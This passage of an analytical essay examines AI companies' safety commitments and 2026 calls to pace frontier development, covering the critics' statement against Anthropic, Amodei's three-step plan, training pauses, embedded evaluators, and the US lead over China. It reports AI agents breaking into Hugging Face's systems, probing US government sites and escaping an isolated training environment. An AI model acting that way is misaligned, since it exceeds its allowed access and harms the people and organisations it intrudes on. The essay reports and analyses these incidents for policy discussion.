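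The early warnings, private emails and alarmed employees make me think that many of these people really are afraid of AI. But their fear is much less useful for predicting which rules their companies will accept. Amodei has been fairly open about the conflict between safety and commercial interests. Fortune (2025) reports that he denied running "safety theater" but said Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

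### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

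The signatories disagree about almost everything else. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, campaigners who want AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, as saying that the signatories were all worried by a company convinced that "its own dominance is the greater good".

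The center gave three grounds of unequal strength in its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). One is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Mowshowitz read the company's filing similarly, as a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless AI did the work of improving AI.

The center is also right that in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It says the company weakened its pledges "quietly", but Anthropic announced this change and published its reasons.

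The charge about lobbying is partly right. Anthropic asked for a weaker version of SB 1047, and its draft federal bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But the statement leaves out that Anthropic also supported SB 53 when other companies opposed it, and that it paid for campaigns on behalf of candidates who want stricter rules.

Some of the critics have interests of their own. Hendrycks has advised xAI, and his organization's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. Igor Babuschkin, another signatory, co-founded xAI and now runs a different AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models. Pearl and Pinker have none of these ties, and the ties don't make the charges false.

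Max Tegmark signed too, although a panel from his Future of Life Institute had given Anthropic the highest grade, a C+. He can consistently believe that Anthropic is the most careful of these companies and that it isn't safe. The statement singles out Anthropic because the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company", and it doesn't name a safer one.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement directly. When Coxon resigned in September, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The claim about safeguards compares Anthropic with other companies, so it doesn't answer the charge that the whole industry is unsafe. In October, when Calvin asked on X why anyone should trust Anthropic after its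 draft bill leaked, Amodei replied with his usual argument about a race to the top.

He gave his longest answer on lobbying on 7 December, in reply to a critic. He said Anthropic would support compulsory tests and audits, employee-level access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow down AI that improves itself, and powers to delay or block dangerous models. He also said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, which is close to the opposite of what the October draft would have done. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese report that reproduces his post, adds that he expects the next few months to be busy for AI legislation and plans to take part in the lobbying himself. That involvement will make it harder for him to say again that he hadn't read a bill.

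## What happened when leaders called for a slowdown in 2026?

The argument over how fast to develop AI had begun that summer, months before Amodei's December promises about lobbying. In July, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies signed a public letter about pacing AI development. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* lists Amodei, OpenAI researchers and Meta executives among the signatories. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, gives the number of staff who signed as 1,134.

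The letter was milder than the headline. The signatories wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". They also wanted government support for an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Someone could sign the letter without wanting any company to slow down yet, which probably made it easier for a chief executive and Meta's managers to sign.

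*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. On 6 September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", an AI system that helps develop AI. The same day its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, stronger than Astra, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

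Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the day OpenAI announced the proof. He had worked for both companies, and Axios reported that he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Hubinger agreed and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh applies the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" and "voice". People who think an institution is going wrong can leave, as Coxon did, or stay and argue, as the July signatories did.

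### Nine hours on 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on the Saturday after Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents that behaved as badly but were more capable might take over the entire internet. He asked every company to act as if the incident had happened to it, and acknowledged that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic.

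His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives embedded evaluators a permanent place inside it. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
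3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. The other two steps depend on other people. Umoh observes that the limits Amodei proposed required the whole industry to coordinate.

Amodei also explained why he had not wanted to slow down in 2023, when thousands of people, including Musk, called for a six-month pause. He said the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the danger. This argument is reasonable for laboratory research but weaker for laws, inspection methods and talks with China, which all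 take years and could have started with the models available in 2023.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of three rival companies replied that day. Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, quoted the essay on X an hour after it appeared and wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

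In an interview also published that day, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Postponing the listing could cost OpenAI a lot of money, so it is a more serious act than a post on X. But Altman gave the interview on the Friday, before the essay appeared, so he wasn't responding to it. OpenAI's legal structure had also made a listing difficult.

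Amodei had asked the US government for an exemption from antitrust law so that companies could arrange a slowdown together without legal risk. The following Monday, Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman*. He said OpenAI would write a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to proceed, before any training run that it expected to "significantly increase capability". He wrote that older safety policies had mostly covered the release of finished models and had left out what happens during development.

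### Who disagreed

Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had rejected a pause four days before the essay. "We can't pause," he said, because China would not, and if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". On the Saturday night, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

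Zuckerberg also rejected a coordinated slowdown. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety by themselves. Because Zuckerberg controls Meta's shareholder votes, he could decide without the agreement of its board or other shareholders, and his refusal alone kept one of the largest developers out of the slowdown.

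President Trump also rejected a slowdown. In the last full week of September he met Xi Jinping, and the two agreed to share information on the dangers of AI. Afterwards Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. He also thinks fears about AI are overblown, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Others thought the company leaders had asked for too little. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wanted a compulsory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

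### How much time does the lead over China allow?

Amodei accepted part of Bessent's argument. He wrote that pacing among democracies is "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes". If American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pass them.

Suppose American companies are six months ahead and cut their speed by a quarter, while Chinese companies continue as before (the numbers are invented). The American companies lose three months of their lead each year, so it is gone after two years. By then they have gained six months for safety work, equal to the lead they started with. A gentler slowdown would spread those six months over a longer period but wouldn't add to them.

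Amodei wanted an extra year or two. Nobody knows how long America's lead over China is, but few people think it is that long. By July the Chinese model Kimi K3 had reached the level of the best American models on sale, although American companies had stronger ones that they had not released. Democracies therefore probably can't gain the time he asked for by pacing themselves on their own, which was his second step, unless the lead grows or China slows too.

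The lead could grow if China had fewer chips. Anthropic has argued that democracies are well ahead in computing power and should mainly avoid giving up that advantage, which is why Amodei wants to keep export controls while negotiating. Keeping the controls could make the third step harder, because a Chinese official might conclude that the United States was asking for cooperation while trying to cripple China's industry.

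Chinese progress may also depend partly on American progress, because Chinese developers learn from published research and train their models on the answers of American models. In the example above, suppose Chinese companies slow by an eighth when American companies slow by a quarter. The lead then lasts four years instead of two, and the Americans gain twelve months instead of six. People who warn about China often say both that it depends on copying and that it would race ahead if America slowed. The first claim makes the second less likely, so anyone who thinks China mostly copies should be less worried about slowing down.

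By late November, Amodei was praising the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline can help in an emergency, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. In September, Berkowitz had found nobody in China who had similarly changed their mind. In October, the Chinese company Moonshot launched an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### The pauses and delays

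OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that have reported slowing their training for safety reasons.

| Company | What it slowed | For how long | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, summer | Some training of its most advanced models | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | An AI agent escaped from an isolated training environment |
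| Anthropic, announced in November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |
| Anthropic, announced in November | Use of new models to improve later ones | 14 days per model | An experiment in limiting self-improvement |

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) links to the magazine's August report of the two-week pause.

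OpenAI's September halt to AI training became public on the 25th or 26th, just after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident of having more safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the halt had begun about five days earlier and ended on 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, saying it had tightened security and cut off internet access during such training. For three weeks, then, outsiders could think OpenAI was still holding back when it wasn't, and rivals have little reason to join a halt if they can't tell whether it is still in effect.

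Anthropic's delay is harder to check because companies don't publish when they plan to start training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

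After Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. This delays a cycle in which each model helps to build the next. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic's own wait is about a fifth as long, which suggests he thinks one company can reasonably do much less alone.

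### How much time did they gain?

The AI Futures Project estimated the effects using a model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of the research. Lifland, who works there, gives the median results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

| Measure | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- |
| One six-week delay of pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
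| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | AI can do all AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | The same two points arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

A six-week delay to a training run gains only two or three days because Anthropic's researchers keep working and can find better methods to use when the run starts. The wait between models has a larger effect because it recurs with each generation and keeps researchers from using the next model to speed up their work.

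These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will come to do its own research. Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect of delaying pretraining, and stresses that the longer wait could have a wide range of results. The group also favors a much slower pace than Amodei does, though it would gain nothing by making its preferred kind of measure look weak.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six-week delay. If Anthropic's nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is about half of its lead, so the delay could badly hurt its competitive position. But the delay hardly changes when somebody builds a dangerous system, because other companies carry on and Anthropic's own research continues. A large sacrifice is good evidence that a leader means what he says, but it can still do very little to reduce the danger.

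OpenAI also kept competing during its pauses. Within three weeks of the August report that it was slowing down, it had released Astra and announced the proof. The September halt applied to training and internal use, so customers could keep using the models already on sale. Altman had written that progress would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases and monitoring have significant costs. Outsiders can't measure how fast a company could otherwise have progressed, so a company can always say that it is pacing.

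### Outsiders inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could make such claims easier to check. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its risk assessments and that Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had attacked. OpenAI had promised to take embedded evaluators by mid-September, and in November it announced agreements with its first four, including METR.

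Amodei compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. The comparison leaves out the supervisors' power to order a bank to change what it does, whereas a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also send them away.

Four days after Amodei's essay came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The article says that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the people it would be checking, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

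METR's conduct suggests that its lack of power is a more serious problem than its friendship with Anthropic. METR has published conclusions that embarrassed the company despite that friendship, but it couldn't stop Anthropic from removing key evidence from its November assessment. METR did have the right to disclose the removal, say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, and state its main conclusions about risk freely.

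That arrangement may work better for verifying a slowdown than for assessing risk. Readers need to see and debate the evidence to judge whether a model is dangerous, but a trustworthy yes or no is enough to tell them whether Anthropic really postponed a training run by six weeks. METR could provide that answer if Anthropic asked, without revealing many secrets, and a rival deciding whether to slow down could rely on it.

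Companies also have to agree on what to limit. On 30 November, the day Amodei disclosed Anthropic's delay, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

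OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 half the time and 1/8 the other half, the geometric mean of those probabilities is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. Companies can calculate and compare this number. However, reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI had halted in September, can make a model much better at acting on its own without making it better at predicting text. Companies that agreed only on a perplexity limit could keep competing in that later stage of training.

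Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Their proposal would require more of the industry than pacing would, but so far it doesn't oblige OpenAI to do anything.

### Did the leaders cause the change?

The strongest sign of Amodei's influence is that OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators within four days. Both companies had agreements with evaluators by the end of November. This is what we would expect from Amodei's race to the top, and the dates are public, unlike his stories about recruits.

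Even here, Amodei's essay is not the only possible explanation. Days before it appeared, OpenAI had published its own plan, which included common requirements for independent assessment. OpenAI had also offered to work with other companies to slow development, with or without the government's support. That autumn, companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence and pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Amodei may have determined what form the checks took and led OpenAI to act sooner, but the idea of outside checks was already popular.

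Musk's endorsement is more surprising, because he had avoided earlier calls and had no obvious reason to praise a competitor. But no slowdown at xAI has followed. Hassabis called the plan the right path, but Google hasn't reported a slowdown either. Both men spoke on a Saturday when three famous competitors were saying the same thing, so their statements show only what they were willing to say publicly in that situation.

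Most of the pressure for a slowdown came before Amodei's essay, including the attack on Hugging Face, the staff letter, OpenAI's first pause, Pachocki's warning and Coxon's resignation. Amodei had signed the letter, and he named the attack as one of his two reasons. Coxon's resignation probably didn't prompt the essay, because it came only four days earlier and a 3,800-word essay with a three-step plan probably took longer than that to prepare. But the resignation may have affected when Amodei published.

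The industry also faced political pressure. The congressional elections were 51 days away, data centers were unpopular, and lawmakers were urging the Speaker of the House to keep them in session to act on AI. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

That explanation fits the September statements better than Anthropic's actions in November. The election was over by then, so Sacks's suspicion of an "election-season psyop" doesn't apply to them. Amodei may still have wanted to impress the incoming Congress, where he expected new bills. He also disclosed the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company already had the money from the sale. But he could have impressed Congress with a speech alone, which would have been a smaller sacrifice than a six-week delay.

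OpenAI's two halts are weaker evidence of a leader's influence, because each followed a serious failure of its own systems that almost any chief executive might have stopped to fix. Altman still had some choice over how long to stop and how much to disclose, and OpenAI says the September halt came "at a real competitive cost". No such failure prompted Anthropic's delay, so it is the clearest case in these months of leaders choosing to go slower than they had to.

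The leaders had less influence on the government. The heads of four leading companies said that AI development should slow down, and the president answered within two weeks that it would not. Company leaders had helped persuade Washington that it was in a race with China, and officials cited that race as their reason for refusing when some of those leaders asked for restraint.

### Why don't they agree to stop?

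Katja Grace, an AI researcher known for her surveys of other researchers, asks why people say a halt is so hard to coordinate when those racing include Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who have all said that AI could be catastrophic. They are rich, clever and well connected, and one is a champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. If they decided together to pause, she thinks they could probably win over the others they needed and work out how to police the deal. She also wonders what prevents any of them from talking to China's leader.

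One reply is that most of these leaders' power depends on their backers. Investors, lenders and parent companies let Altman, Amodei and Hassabis command huge resources because they expect faster progress in return, and they might withdraw their support if progress stopped. Musk is less dependent on others, but he too needs capital from people who expect growth. On this view, if the four announced a halt, they could soon lose control of anything important.

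The events of 2026 only partly support the argument that AI leaders don't slow down mainly because they could be dismissed. If that were the main obstacle, Musk and Zuckerberg, whom nobody can dismiss, should have slowed first. They have reported no slowdown, while Altman and Amodei have each reported one and kept their jobs. The argument is more convincing for a halt lasting years. Investors may accept a six-week slowdown, but they would be less patient with a company that owed tens of billions of dollars for computers and had promised not to use them to build better AI.

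A simpler answer is that these leaders don't want to stop. Altman says pacing is not stopping. Amodei rejects even a pause, though he wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In January he had said he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined, which is consistent with rejecting one if he thinks China never would join.

The four would also have to trust one another. Musk and Altman's earlier agreement about who should control AI, made when they founded OpenAI, ended in court. Each leader may also overestimate his chance of winning, as governments often do before a war, and therefore see a draw as a loss.

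American antitrust law is another obstacle. It bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to train weaker models or release them later could count as such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that competition on price would endanger public safety. Customers who thought a slowdown had cost them money might also sue.

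The law lets a company slow down by itself, say so publicly and invite others to follow, as Anthropic did. Companies can usually also publish safety research and help write technical standards, and Altman is right that OpenAI needed no permission to write safety cases. The legal risk comes from private deals over speed, such as a promise that neither company will start a certain training run before spring. Amodei's second step includes limits of that kind, so he has reason to want an exemption. With an exemption, though, companies could also use meetings about slowing down to keep prices high or newcomers out.

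Even a lawful agreement among the four would leave out Meta, the Chinese companies and any new startups. Researchers who disliked a halt could leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023, and suppliers could sell their chips to someone else. A lasting halt would therefore need governments to bind the companies that hadn't agreed, and the US government has said it doesn't want a halt.

The AI Futures Project thinks the leaders should press for a halt anyway. It supports several of Amodei's proposals, including mandatory risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, but it expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. It therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed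 determined to race regardless, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing the race.

The group would also rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than rely on safety cases, because computing power is easier to count. A safety case requires someone to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that.

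If the United States paused first, it would lose some of its lead before anyone knew how China would respond, and Bessent would presumably call that reckless. But while it waits for China to move first, models keep improving, and each government can cite the other as its reason not to begin. If the American lead is only a few months, Beijing would have to respond very quickly to a pause meant to open negotiations.
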